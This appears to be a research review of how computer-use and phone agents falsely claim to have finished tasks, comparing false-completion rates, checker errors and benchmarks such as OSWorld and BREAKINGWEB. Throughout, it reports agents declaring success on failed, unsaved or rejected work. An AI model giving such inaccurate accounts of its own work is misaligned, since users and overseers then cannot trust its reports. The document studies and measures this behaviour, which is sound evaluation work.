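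Eleven of the 100 tasks in Su and colleagues' sample failed in every run, with or without the monitor. The agent itself stopped with a wrong result in 27 of the 33 runs without the monitor and 26 of the 33 with it, so it still ends tasks wrongly when it sees a settled screen. But *OSWorld* is a largely static benchmark, where servers probably rarely reject a form late. These results don't rule out a larger effect on websites where such rejections are common.

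### Old or unchanged page structure

When an agent reads a page's structure (the DOM) instead of a screenshot, the software gives the model a new snapshot of that structure after each action. A click may have done nothing, and the new snapshot may be identical to the last one, but the loop continues as if the step had worked. Shao and colleagues found that failures in agents relying only on structure were concentrated at the planning stage, where the software treated such snapshots as evidence of progress.

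Failing to compare snapshots of the page before and after an action is a form of progress check failure, the most widespread pattern, which affected 26 of the 40 applications (65%). The published examples mostly show agents repeating themselves, so that percentage is a poor guide to how often agents falsely report completion. In one example, taking a screenshot closed a dropdown menu, so the agent kept reopening the menu and never chose an option. Skipping the comparison could still lead to a false report of success if the step that did nothing was the one meant to save or submit the work. Comparing snapshots wouldn't settle every case, because a successful save can leave the page unchanged.

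A DOM snapshot can also be older than its accompanying screenshot. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected examples from live websites in which a clock, counter or price ticker updated after the software captured the DOM but before it took the screenshot. When models received both the DOM and the screenshot, they gave the outdated value in up to 88% of these cases. Misreading the screenshot doesn't explain these errors. In a related test with deliberately altered page text, GPT-5.4 read 93% of the items correctly from the screenshot alone, but it followed the altered text on 51% of the items it had read correctly.

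If a page briefly displays "Saved" and then replaces it with an error, an agent that receives a DOM captured before the error appeared could rely on "Saved" even though the screenshot shows the error. Zhang and colleagues asked models about values on a page, not whether a task was complete, so it is unknown how often an outdated DOM would make an agent stop too early.

### Finding the faults in the code

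Many of these defects are visible in an application's code. Shao and colleagues turned their patterns into MALVAGUARD, a program that checks code without running it. It finds each place where an application observes the screen, calls the model or performs an action, then searches the surrounding code for the appropriate safeguard, such as a second look at the page before the application reports success. If it finds none, it issues a warning, and it groups related warnings into one suspected defect.

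The researchers tested the checker on 20 further applications in which they had listed 112 defects by hand. It reported 150 suspected defects, of which 86 were on that list. Its precision was therefore 57.3% (86 of 150) and its recall 76.8% (86 of 112). Both figures depend on how complete the list was, because a real defect missing from the list would count as a false alarm if the checker reported it and would not count at all if the checker missed it.

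The checker found every listed defect in four patterns, including tool schema mismatch, where the missing safeguard belongs in the same place as the faulty code. It missed some defects in three other patterns (progress check failures, missing preconditions and target grounding errors) because their safeguards may be spread over several files. It found none of the escalation failures, which depend on barriers such as CAPTCHAs that appear only when the agent runs.

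The checker raised false alarms for a similar reason, when a safeguard existed outside the code it examined. In Skyvern, it correctly flagged the helper that returns "completed=True" but wrongly flagged a 0.3-second pause after an Escape keypress. That pause was part of a recovery routine that hands control back to the model if the next attempt fails, but the checker had not connected this safeguard to the pause.

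## How to count false completions

To measure how often an agent wrongly reports success, someone has to run many tasks, compare the agent's reports with the underlying state, and divide the number of false completions by a total. Finding a fault in the agent's code doesn't give a developer this rate. Papers use three different totals, often under similar names, and the results for the same agent can differ by a factor of five.

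### Three rates

Let $N$ be the number of runs, $F$ the number that failed, and $C$ the number that the agent ended by declaring the task finished. Let $X$ be the number of false completions, which are the runs counted in both $F$ and $C$.

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures | $X/F$ | The chance that a failed run ends with a claim of success |
| Share of all runs | $X/N$ | The chance that a new task will end in a false completion |
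| Share of claims | $X/C$ | The chance that a claim of success is wrong |

A person who has just received a "done" message needs to know what share of such claims are false. A manager about to give an agent 1,000 tasks can use false completions as a share of all runs to estimate how many will be wrongly marked as finished. Anyone who relies on the agent to report its own failures needs to know what share of failures it claims as finished. If that share is 90%, the agent reports at most one failure in ten.

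All three are in use. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* reports a share of failures: 111 of 125 failed tasks, or 89%, were "silent miscompletions". *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which tests agents on computer-aided design, reports a "silent-failure rate" as a share of all attempts, and counts a failure as silent only if the attempt produced a valid solid object. *Coati* (2026), a phone agent, had a "false-completion rate" of 8.0% before its developers added a final check, with 9 of 112 declared completions being false. The 89% and the 8.0% can't be compared to judge which agent is more trustworthy, because they have different denominators.

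To convert one rate into another, a reader needs the missing totals:

$$\frac{X}{C} = \frac{X}{F}\cdot\frac{F}{C}.$$

If a paper reports only the percentage of failures, without the numbers of failures and completion claims, readers cannot work out how far to trust a "done" message.

### Two agents on the same tasks

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports enough counts to calculate all three rates for two agents. The paper develops an alarm for failing runs and tests both agents on the same 361 *OSWorld* tasks, with a limit of 100 steps. The stronger agent is a pipeline in which the model qwen3.7-plus plays three roles: a gate that refuses impossible tasks, a planner, and an executor that operates the computer. The weaker agent is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model.

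| | Pipeline | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ($N$) | 361 | 361 |
| Failures ($F$) | 71 | 248 |
| Claims of success ($C$) | 331 | 214 |
| False completions ($X$) | 64 | 118 |
| Share of failures ($X/F$) | 90% | 48% |
| Share of all runs ($X/N$) | 18% | 33% |
| Share of claims ($X/C$) | 19% | 55% |

The pipeline would give its user about half as many false completions as UI-TARS, and 81% of its completion claims would be correct, compared with 44.9% for UI-TARS. False completions still make up almost twice as large a share of the pipeline's failures. That share excludes successes, so it doesn't account for an agent failing less often.

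The two agents also failed in different ways. The pipeline stopped by itself in all but seven of its 71 failures. Six of those seven reached the step limit, and a content filter ended the other. UI-TARS reached the limit in 147 runs, and a run cut off there can't end in a false claim. Running out of steps therefore explains much of why false claims made up a smaller share of its failures.

Kumar and colleagues instead conclude that greater capability removed the agent's willingness to report trouble, because they count 142 self-declared failures for UI-TARS and none for the pipeline. But the 214 claims and the 147 runs that reached the limit add up to exactly 361, which casts doubt on this conclusion and suggests that most of the 142 "declarations" were runs that the limit had cut off.

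The pipeline's instructions also discouraged the executor from reporting failure. Its prompt told it to call "fail" as soon as it thought a task impossible, but a later passage reserved "fail" for unrecoverable errors such as a lost connection and told the executor not to second-guess the gate. The executor never called "fail" in roughly 9,100 model calls. The gate refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks in the set, and the seven it let through all ended in false completions. In four of those seven, the executor had written in its reasoning that the task was infeasible before it deferred to the gate, so it had not misread the screen. Leaving out all seven runs barely changes the share of failures (57 of 64, or 89%), but the restriction on "fail" applied to the other runs too.

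The same pattern can appear when a single agent improves. In *RUIBench*, Claude Code controlled a robot in three ways, with 90 runs for each. When it issued one action at a time, it failed 38 runs and falsely claimed success in 27 of them, or 71%. When it wrote short programs that could observe the scene between actions, it failed 22 runs and falsely claimed success in 19, or 86%. False completions fell by almost a third, but their share of failures rose, so judging by that share alone would make the better design look worse.

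The average share of correct claims can also mislead, because it combines easy and hard tasks. In the pipeline's runs, 88% of the claims made within ten steps were correct, but only 41% of those made after more than fifty. Long runs tend to involve harder tasks, so this doesn't show that length itself causes false claims. Still, a "done" message at the end of a long run is much less reliable than the overall figure of 81% suggests.

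### What counts as a claim

The simplest way to label a run is by its final action. Kumar and colleagues counted a completion claim whenever the executor called "done". However, this rule assumes that the agent could have chosen a different action.

Some agents can't report failure. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that work through programming interfaces, without a screen. On AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in personal apps, agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished. Advani excluded those two, along with runs that wrote no status, and found that 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failures (75.8%) had ended in "success". Including the two designs would have counted all their failed runs that reached the last step as false completions, and the figure would have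 reflected the program around the model more than the model's judgment. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) raises a similar doubt about simulated household robots. A robot that reports success without having made any progress may have misjudged the situation, or it may be using the report as its default way to exit.

When an agent ends with a message to the user, a researcher has to decide whether the message counts as a claim that the task is done. Advani used keyword rules to classify 1,730 failed customer-service conversations. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" marked a false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" marked an honest failure. If a message matched both lists or neither, Advani called it ambiguous. For example, "I've successfully updated your address but I cannot issue the refund" would match both.

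The rules labelled 616 conversations as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous. False successes were 35.6% of all failures. Dropping the ambiguous conversations raises the figure to 45%, and counting them all as false successes raises it to 56%. Human readers agreed with the rules' labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200, but the sample contained no ambiguous conversations, so this agreement doesn't show which figure is closest.

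Runs that end without any claim cause the same difficulty. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that write code to control robots, counts them separately. Two systems built on the model Opus each falsely claimed success in 48% of the failures where they made an explicit claim. As a share of all failures, the rates were 34.2% and 26.8%. The second system looks more reliable on this measure because it made no claim in 44% of its failures, compared with 29% for the first.

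Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *OSWorld* gives partial credit on some tasks, and Kumar and colleagues treated any score below 0.99 as a failure. Thirteen of the pipeline's 71 failures had earned partial credit. Under this rule, if an agent formatted nine of ten table cells and declared the task finished, the result would count as a false completion, just as it would if the agent had changed nothing. The rule makes sense for payment terms, where a nearly correct value is still wrong, but it treats mistakes of very different severity the same way.

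### Labels that describe the cause

Some researchers read each trajectory and record why it failed. Their labels give more information than the final action does, but the names can be misleading. In their study of commands from blind computer users, Kodandaram and colleagues attribute 19.1% of partly completed attempts (410 of 2,148) to "termination failures", a label that covers agents that stopped too early as well as agents that repeated an action or carried on to no effect. One agent created the new Excel sheet it was asked for, didn't notice that it had finished, and kept adding sheets, which is the opposite of a false completion.

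*DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, applies its labels only to runs in which the agent declared the task complete but the final check failed. In one of its five categories, which is close to the Save form, the agent tries to save, send or submit something, then declares the task complete without a new observation to confirm that the result persisted. Even this label doesn't record why the agent stopped.

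A stricter rule assigns each failure to the earliest error that made the run unsuccessful. Suppose the agent tries to click Save, misses the button and declares that the payment term has been changed. Classifying the run by its final action would make it a false completion, but the stricter rule counts it as a misplaced click and leaves the false claim out of the statistics.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 122 genuine failures on desktop and web benchmarks. In the largest category, with 36 runs, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. In one run it clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page stayed the same. In another 20 runs the agent got stuck in planning loops, and in 18 it violated the instructions. Only eight failures were premature terminations (6.6%), and four were missed or incorrect verification (3.3%).

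These 12 runs make up about 10% of the failures, whereas 90% of the pipeline's failures ended in false claims. The two percentages come from different agents and also measure different things. The 90% is based on how runs ended, while the 10% counts only runs in which stopping or checking was the first thing to go wrong. Dong and colleagues don't report how many of the other 110 failed runs also ended with a claim of success.

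Causes are also harder to agree on than outcomes. Dong and colleagues had two language models label every run independently. They measured agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa, which equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.71 for whether the run was a genuine failure but only 0.41 for why it failed, so small differences between categories of cause mean little.

### When the checker is wrong

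Every rate so far depends on a checker that decides which runs failed. If the checker wrongly fails a run in which the agent finished the task and reported success, that run is counted as a false completion.

Dong and colleagues measured this error directly. They took 150 public runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, 57 from *OSWorld* and 93 from four web benchmarks. Two models reviewed the steps and screenshots of every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

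| Verdict after review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine failure | 122 | 81.3% |
| Good result that the checker rejected | 16 | 10.7% |
| Broken task that no agent could complete | 7 | 4.7% |
| Unclear from the record | 5 | 3.3% |

The benchmarks were therefore wrong in 23 of the 150 cases, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In one task on the web benchmark WebArena, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the checker marked the answer wrong, so a simple tally would have counted it as a false completion. One of the broken tasks concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

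The 15.3% is uncertain because it depends on who reviewed the verdicts. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers saw, which were the harder cases, individual reviewers judged between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong. Some verdicts also depended on the screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the images, one model changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and the other changed 13.

The *OSWorld* runs in the audit used a version of the benchmark that its maintainers had already repaired. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent about two months working on more than 300 reported problems. Some checkers had rejected spreadsheet formulas that worked as well as the reference answer. Some tasks listed as impossible could in fact be done, for example by installing an extension in the code editor VS Code. An agent that found such a solution and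 called "done" would have looked overconfident even though it was right. Even after the repairs, Dong and colleagues found that the checkers had rejected good work in eight of the 57 *OSWorld* runs, or 14%.

If the same proportion applied to the pipeline's 64 false completions, about nine of them would be real successes. False completions would then fall from 19% to 17% of the pipeline's claims but stay close to 90% of its failures, because the nine runs would be subtracted from both the false completions and the failures. This correction is rough because the audit covered other agents.

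The true correction for a strong agent may well be larger. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 3% of completed tasks. If an agent completes 30 of 100 tasks, about one of its 71 recorded failures will be the checker's mistake. If it completes 90, about three of its 13 recorded failures will be, or more than a fifth. As agents improve, researchers have more reason to read the failed runs before calling them false completions.

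Checkers can also accept bad work, which hides false completions. Dong and colleagues sampled only runs scored as failures, so their audit can't measure how often this happens. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 runs that human annotators had marked as successful in AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent trajectories, and judged eight of them failures. In one, the task called for an item pictured in a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a screenshot from a phone. Thirty runs are too few for a precise rate, but they show that recorded successes can include false completions.

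### When the test software saves the work

Even when the checker works perfectly, the test software can hide a false completion by saving work the agent left unsaved. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. After the agent stops or runs out of steps, the software tries to save the work in applications where saving matters before running the checkers.

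A run can then pass even though the agent never saved its work, as on the *OSWorld* tasks where the software saves files before checking them. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether an agent can edit a spreadsheet, but the count excludes the error that the Save form illustrates.

Wei and colleagues don't report how many runs passed because of the automatic save. A benchmark could measure this by copying the files when the agent stops, running the checker on the copy, and running it again after the save. In runs that fail the first check and pass the second, the agent left its work unsaved. Until someone publishes that comparison, a low rate of false completions on a benchmark that saves automatically is weak evidence that an agent remembers to save.

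### Testing whether the screen is to blame

Even a perfect count of false completions wouldn't show how many of them a visible element caused. To find that out, a researcher would have to give the same agent the same task with and without the element, keeping everything else the same.

The false "Settings saved" banner in the accounting program could provide such a test. The server rejects the new payment term in both versions of the program, but only one version shows the banner after the agent presses Save. In a hypothetical example, if the agent wrongly declares completion in 40 of 100 runs with the banner and 15 of 100 without it, the banner raises the rate by 25 percentage points. The other 15 points have some other cause, such as a habit of stopping after pressing Save. A false completion in a run with the banner therefore isn't proof that the banner misled the agent, because some of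 those 40 runs would have ended the same way without it.

The comparison between runs with and without the banner should use false completions as a share of all runs. Without the banner, the agent might look again, discover the minimum term and report that it can't make the change, so the banner can affect how many runs end in a claim of completion. Dividing by the number of claims would then compare different selections of runs. Each version also needs many repetitions, because a model can act differently on identical screens. Starting every run from a saved copy of the computer's state, taken just before the agent presses Save, would remove differences that arise earlier in the task.

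A second pair of versions, in which the server accepts the change, would measure any problems caused by removing the banner, such as needless repeated saves. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) is the closest to this design, with matched runs on normal and altered websites. But an alteration that forges a success message changes both the outcome and what the agent sees, so comparing it with the normal site doesn't isolate the message's effect.

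## How often it happens on desktops and phones

Measured rates of false completion on desktops and phones range from 3% of an agent's failures to all of them. Much of the spread comes from differences in how each agent is built, how many steps it is allowed to take and which total the researchers divide by. None of the studies below ran a controlled test of how the screen's contents affect claims of completion, so their rates count all wrong claims, whatever the cause.

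Two of the main sources, *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (benchmark name ParaGUIBench) and *OSWorld 2.0*, use desktops. The other three use Android phones. In *MobileBench-OL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents in 80 Chinese apps on real handsets. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) focuses on tasks that require the agent to remember information from earlier screens. In *SPA-BENCH*, Chen, Yuen and colleagues (2025) tested older agents, most of them built on GPT-4o.

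| Platform | Source | Agents | Tasks | Step limit | Rate | What the rate shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, 2026 | ParaGUI (GPT-5.4 with Seed-1.8) | 233 | 200 | 89% of failures, 48% of all runs | Wrong claims |
| Desktop | *OSWorld 2.0*, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 108 | 500 | At least 74% of failures ended before the limit | Early endings, with or without a claim |
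| Phone | Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Six agents | 1,080 | Three times the steps a person needs | 20% to 69% of all runs | Wrong claims |
| Phone | *MemGUI-Bench*, 2026 | Eleven agents | 128 | Varies by task | At most 28% of failures | An upper limit on wrong claims |
| Phone | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Seven GPT-4o agents | 150 | A preset maximum | 10% to 49% of claims | Wrong claims |

The main text of *OSWorld 2.0* doesn't report how many failed runs end in each way, and *MemGUI-Bench* sorts its failures by other criteria. For both, the table gives limits derived from their step counts and timeouts.

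### A team of agents on the desktop

ParaGUI is a team of agents. A planner, GPT-5.4, splits each task into parts and assigns them to up to five workers, each a Seed-1.8 model with its own Linux desktop. A worker can take up to 25 steps per assignment, and the team can take up to 200 per task. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner a written summary and the locations of any files it produced. The planner then assigns more work or ends the task with an answer.

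The team completed 108 of the 233 tasks and reported success on 111 of the 125 it failed. If it also reported success on all 108 it completed, about half of its success reports (111 of 219) were false.

The planner never receives a screenshot, so a screen can't mislead it directly, but it can pass on a worker's mistake or add its own. The researchers read all 111 runs and gave each one main cause. In 59 runs (53%), a worker got a solvable part of the task wrong, for example by misreading a value, clicking the wrong place or searching so literally that it reported an existing item as "not found". The planner caused another 33. In 20 of these, it divided the work badly, as when it told each worker to bookmark the cheapest item in its own shop and never compared the shops. In the other 13, it combined correct results into a wrong answer. In the remaining 19 runs (17%), a worker claimed success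 on a part it had not solved.

Those 19 runs come closest to pure errors in judging completion. In the other 92, an earlier mistake had spoiled the result and the team didn't notice. Some of the 59 worker errors involve misreading the screen, but misreading a price is different from taking a visible element as proof that the task is done. The researchers don't count either kind of error separately.

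In one published run, a worker editing a spreadsheet dragged the mouse inside an existing selection, which moved the cells instead of selecting them. The worker recovered from the mistake. All four workers then reported success, and the planner, which had little information to judge by, answered "Done". The checker rejected the files, which had been saved but with the wrong contents.

The researchers also ran Seed-1.8 alone on the same tasks, and it failed 168 of them. They inspected the runs that ended early and found that most ended with a confident completion action and few with the agent giving up. Its failed runs averaged 36.6 steps and all its runs averaged 36.7, so a user could not have spotted the failures by their length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 155 tasks and averaged 80.1 steps on them. The researchers take this as a sign that it is less prone to stopping early with misplaced confidence.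 But they don't count how its failed runs ended, and a long run can also end in a false claim of completion.

### Six agents on real phones

Wu and colleagues sorted runs by whether they met every success condition for the task and whether the agent ended them with a "Complete" action. "Early termination" is their term for a false completion, in which the agent takes that action although the run hasn't met every condition. An "overdue termination" meets the conditions but continues until the step limit. All other unsuccessful runs count as "failure".

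They report these outcomes as percentages for five groups of tasks. Converting the percentages to numbers of runs and adding them up gives the totals for all 1,080 tasks.

| Agent | Success | Early termination | Overdue termination | Other failure | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 539 | 216 | 29 | 296 | 29% |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 401 | 679 | 0 | 0 | 63% |
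| UI-TARS | 399 | 232 | 71 | 378 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 292 | 397 | 19 | 372 | 58% |
| M3A | 282 | 336 | 27 | 435 | 54% |
| T3A | 122 | 749 | 9 | 200 | 86% |

UI-TARS-1.5 completed the most tasks and had the lowest rate of false completions, at 20% of its runs. T3A had the highest, at 69%. T3A uses the accessibility tree instead of screenshots, so a misleading image can't explain its errors, but an incomplete text description of the screen might.

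Mobile-Agent-V2 ended all 1,080 of its runs with "Complete". Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of high confidence and readiness to stop. The program around the model could also have caused it, as it did with two of the agent designs in Advani's study.

The counts for UI-TARS-1.5 are fairly reliable because people rechecked all of its runs. They found 22 successful runs that the automatic check had rejected and five failed runs that it had accepted. Correcting for both kinds of error puts its false completions between 199 and 221, or 18% to 20% of runs.

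The automatic check looks for certain actions and screen elements and does not read the app's stored data. When the task is to switch to a random profile picture, the agent passes if it taps "Change Avatar" and then "Shuffle". The run would still pass if the app accepted the taps but never stored the picture, so the benchmark can miss the cases where the screen is most misleading.

The researchers came closer to an experiment on what the agent sees when they reran the 310 basic tasks with disturbances. At each step there was a 20% chance that the phone would repeat the action, skip it (much like a missed click on Save), show a page that was still loading or show a pop-up.

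The disturbances had no consistent effect on the number of false completions, which rose from 54 to 60 for UI-TARS-1.5 and from 166 to 194 for Mobile-Agent-V2, but fell from 97 to 46 for M3A and from 229 to 117 for T3A. M3A and T3A had far more failures of other kinds, probably because they often got stuck behind pop-ups. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 60.3% of tasks with skipped actions and 61.0% of undisturbed tasks, so it seems to have recovered from most skipped actions. Wu and colleagues don't break down early terminations by type of disturbance, so their results can't show how often a skipped action led to a false claim.

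### Earlier phone agents

Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of stopping error a year earlier, with different denominators. Their premature termination rate is the share of an agent's completion claims that were false. Their overdue termination rate is the share of runs reaching the step limit in which the task was already complete. The table shows both rates for 150 tasks in English-language apps. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of failures that ended in a false claim of completion.

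| Agent | Tasks completed | Premature rate | Overdue rate | Failures claimed as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 64.0% | 24.4% | 0% | 57% |
| T3A | 48.7% | 36.8% | 13.6% | 51% |
| MobileAgentV2 | 43.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 34% |
| SeeAct | 39.3% | 10.0% | 27.6% | 3% |
| MobileAgent | 38.7% | 10.9% | 9.5% | 7% |
| AppAgent | 34.0% | 34.7% | 19.7% | 17% |
| AutoDroid | 32.7% | 49.4% | 7.8% | 44% |

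SeeAct has the lowest premature rate, but it often failed to detect that a task was complete. It claimed success in only 30 of 150 runs, and three of those claims were false. It completed 59 tasks but continued to the step limit in 32 of them. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which agents that are slower to declare success make fewer false claims but waste more steps.

They also tested four smaller models trained specifically to operate phones, none of which completed more than 5.3% of the tasks. One never claimed success. The other three claimed success 65 times in total, and 64 of those claims were false.

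These claims are also wrong, and there is no evidence about what caused them. To decide whether a task had succeeded, the benchmark looked for expected text on the screen, then asked GPT-4o to judge the screenshots and actions. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human reviewers on the English tasks (F1 of 0.926), but neither check can detect when an app displays a change without saving it.

### What annotators record as the first mistake

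Human labels could in principle separate an agent that misread the screen from one that stopped too soon. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides such labels for 204 failed runs on the original *OSWorld* tasks. Of these runs, 144 came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a limit of 50 steps, 30 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30 from Qwen 3.5. Like Dong and colleagues, the annotators labelled each failure by its earliest mistake.

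*CUADebug* places 110 of the 204 runs (54%) under "task reasoning and control". This category includes ignored constraints, missing steps, lost information and "progress misjudgment", which an earlier draft of the paper defines as "either stopping too early or failing to stop". Even an exact count of progress misjudgments would therefore combine false completions with runs in which the agent failed to stop.

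In one run, the agent had to turn some barely visible slide numbers red in LibreOffice Impress. It clicked once, which selected the frame around a number instead of the text inside. It then applied the formatting and reported success, but the number stayed grey. Following the earliest-mistake rule, the annotators recorded an error in operating the interface rather than a false completion.

Another agent clearly misread the screen, concluding that the chart type "Points and Lines" was already selected when "Points Only" was highlighted, and it produced a chart with no lines. But this happened at step 21, in the middle of the task, and the misread element did not indicate whether the whole task was complete.

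Two annotators chose the same subtype in 85.8% of cases before discussing them, which is high for labels of this kind. However, the annotation tool described in the draft displayed a diagnosis proposed by software, which may have made them more likely to agree.

In a follow-up experiment, Claude continued its 144 failed runs after being told that the task was unfinished and given a list of its earlier actions. It completed 18 of them (12.5%). When it also received a person's diagnosis of the original mistake, it completed 42 (29.2%). The low success rate with the reminder alone suggests that most of the failures were probably more than one forgotten click away from success. These totals don't separate runs that ended in a claim of success from the rest, so the rates could be different for false completions.

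### Stronger agents and the step limit

The desktop comparison by Kumar and colleagues suggested that weak agents often run out of steps, while strong ones usually stop and claim success. The phone results only partly support this pattern. Among the GPT-4o agents in *SPA-BENCH*, the most successful, M3A, had the largest share of failures that ended in a false claim, but the least successful, AutoDroid, had the third-largest share.

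On *MobileBench-OL*, the pattern reverses between the weakest and strongest of the six agents. T3A, the weakest, claimed success in 79% of its failures, excluding overdue runs, while UI-TARS-1.5, the strongest, did so in 42%.

Agents did much worse on *MemGUI-Bench*. The best of the 11 agents completed 32.8% of the 128 tasks on the first attempt, and eight completed fewer than 7%. The paper's *Failure Analysis* covers 1,265 runs, exactly the number of first attempts that failed (11 agents times 128 tasks, minus 143 successes). It attributes 72.3% of these failures to timeouts, in which the agent used up its steps, so at most 27.7% can have ended in a false claim of completion.

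The agents named in the analysis fit the pattern. AppAgent completed 3.1% of the tasks, and 93.9% of its failures were timeouts. Agent-S2 completed 27.3%, and only 22.6% of its failures were timeouts. The overall figure of 72.3% therefore describes a group of mostly weak agents and would be a poor guide to a strong one.

The step limit matters here as well. According to *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), which tests a newer agent on the same benchmark, the limit is

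$$B(g) = 2.5g + 1,$$

where $g$ is presumably the number of steps in a reference solution. A more generous limit would let some slow runs continue until the agent either finished the task or wrongly said it had. Timeouts would fall, and false completions could rise, with no change in the agent's judgment.

The benchmark sorts 343 of the other failures by type of error but doesn't record whether the agent claimed success. An average of 58.9% involved false memories. In one type, agents misremember the steps they have already carried out, which resembles the confusion between intended and completed actions that *WebCanvas* suggests.

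The same agent can also behave very differently from one benchmark to another. Mobile-Agent-V2 reached the step limit in 42% of its runs on *SPA-BENCH* and in none on *MobileBench-OL*. UI-TARS-1.5-7B falsely claimed to have finished in similar shares of its failures, 48% on desktop tasks and 42% on phone tasks. But 55% of its completion claims were false on the desktop, compared with 29% on phones, mainly because it completed a larger share of the phone tasks. Capability affects whether an agent runs out of steps, but someone choosing an agent would learn more from a trial with their own software and step limit than from its leaderboard rank.

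### Long desktop tasks

On the long tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, even the best models fail most of the time, and the step limit accounts for only a minority of their failures. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks in its best configuration and averaged 103 steps per task, with a limit of 500. At most 22 runs can have reached the limit, because 23 would have raised the average above 106 on their own. About 86 runs failed, so at least 64 failures, or about three quarters, must have ended before the limit.

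By the same calculation, at least 74 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed runs ended early. More steps would not have helped it much, because it scored about 14% whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Some of these runs may have ended early because of technical errors or because the model gave up, so the calculation doesn't give a rate of false completion. But it does rule out a lack of steps as the main reason for these failures.

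The failures that *OSWorld 2.0* describes often differ from the Save form. In a reimbursement task, the agent read the rules for account codes, compared the claim with bank charges and submitted the report, but the report could still contain wrong fields or lack supporting documents. Because the agent had carried out the commit step, a confirmation that the report had been submitted would have been true. An agent would still be wrong to treat that confirmation as proof that the task was complete.

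Strong models can also fail to stop after finishing a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) divides each desktop task into an average of 9.2 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, but in some runs it kept taking irrelevant actions after completing every subgoal, sometimes for more than 50 steps.

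## How often web agents stop too soon when a website misbehaves

The desktop and phone benchmarks mostly use software that works as intended, but a website can also fail while appearing to succeed, for example by confirming a change that the server never stored. BREAKINGWEB, the benchmark in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, is the most direct test of how agents handle this. Researchers from Duke University and Amazon had agents attempt each of its 519 tasks twice, once on a normal website and once on a version altered to cause trouble. The instruction, the starting data and the definition of success stayed the same.

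The seven websites are working imitations of Gmail, Amazon, Reddit, Booking and the stock-trading app Robinhood, plus a patient portal and a course-management site. Because the researchers run the servers, they can score each run on the data the server holds at the end. A run passes only if it makes every required change and changes no protected data. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, an agent fails if it marks only four or if it also marks an unrelated email. A change that appears on the page but never reaches the server does not count, so this scoring catches errors that the phone benchmarks' screen-based checks could miss.

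Six agents read each page as text, using a filtered accessibility tree. Three more agents used some of the same models but saw only screenshots. Each run was limited to 40 actions and 10 to 20 minutes. The text-reading agents already had instructions to verify that the task was complete before ending the run.

### How a website produces a false success

When a browser sends a change to a server, the server replies with a status code, and 200 means success. BREAKINGWEB can intercept the request, discard it and send back a forged 200, so the server's data doesn't change. This fault has two versions. The quiet one returns data that resembles a normal success, such as a placeholder cart entry. The other also makes the page display a green "Saved" banner.

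Some faults occur inside the browser. *PrimBench*, the documentation for an earlier version of the benchmark, describes a button that ignores the first few clicks and then works normally. It also describes a form that changes one value as the user submits it, for instance by moving a date back a day. These faults are rare in the final set of tasks. The catalogue has two entries for ignored clicks and 210 for forged replies, so the results are mainly evidence about forged replies.

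A competent user can detect a forged reply by checking the data again, for example by opening the cart and seeing that the item they added is missing. The forged replies stop after a set number of attempts, so pressing the button again eventually works. An ignored click is noticeable because the page doesn't change, and the user can find an altered date by reopening the saved record.

In one shopping task, the agent has to find the cheapest item in the Electronics category, a $7.99 charging cable, and add it to the cart. The researchers added three near-copies of the cable at the same price and forged the replies to the first two attempts to add an item. An agent that doesn't open the cart to check will stop while it is still empty.

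The same task also shows a weakness in the benchmark. The instruction doesn't specify which of the four equally cheap cables to choose, yet the benchmark accepts only the original one. An agent that managed to add the "Pro Edition" cable would arguably have done what the user asked, but the benchmark would record a failure.

### A return that never reached the server

The researchers describe a forged success on the Amazon site in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the page as text, had to return an item. It submitted the return request, but the altered network discarded the request and replied with a forged 200. The agent declared the run finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. The server had no record of a return, so the run failed. The same model received full marks for this task on the normal site.

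A real customer would have waited for a refund on a return that the shop had no record of. Reopening the order would have revealed the problem. It is less clear what the agent relied on, because the researchers don't describe what the page displayed after the forged reply. The agent may have seen a confirmation, or it may have assumed that submitting the form was enough, as it would be on a site that works.

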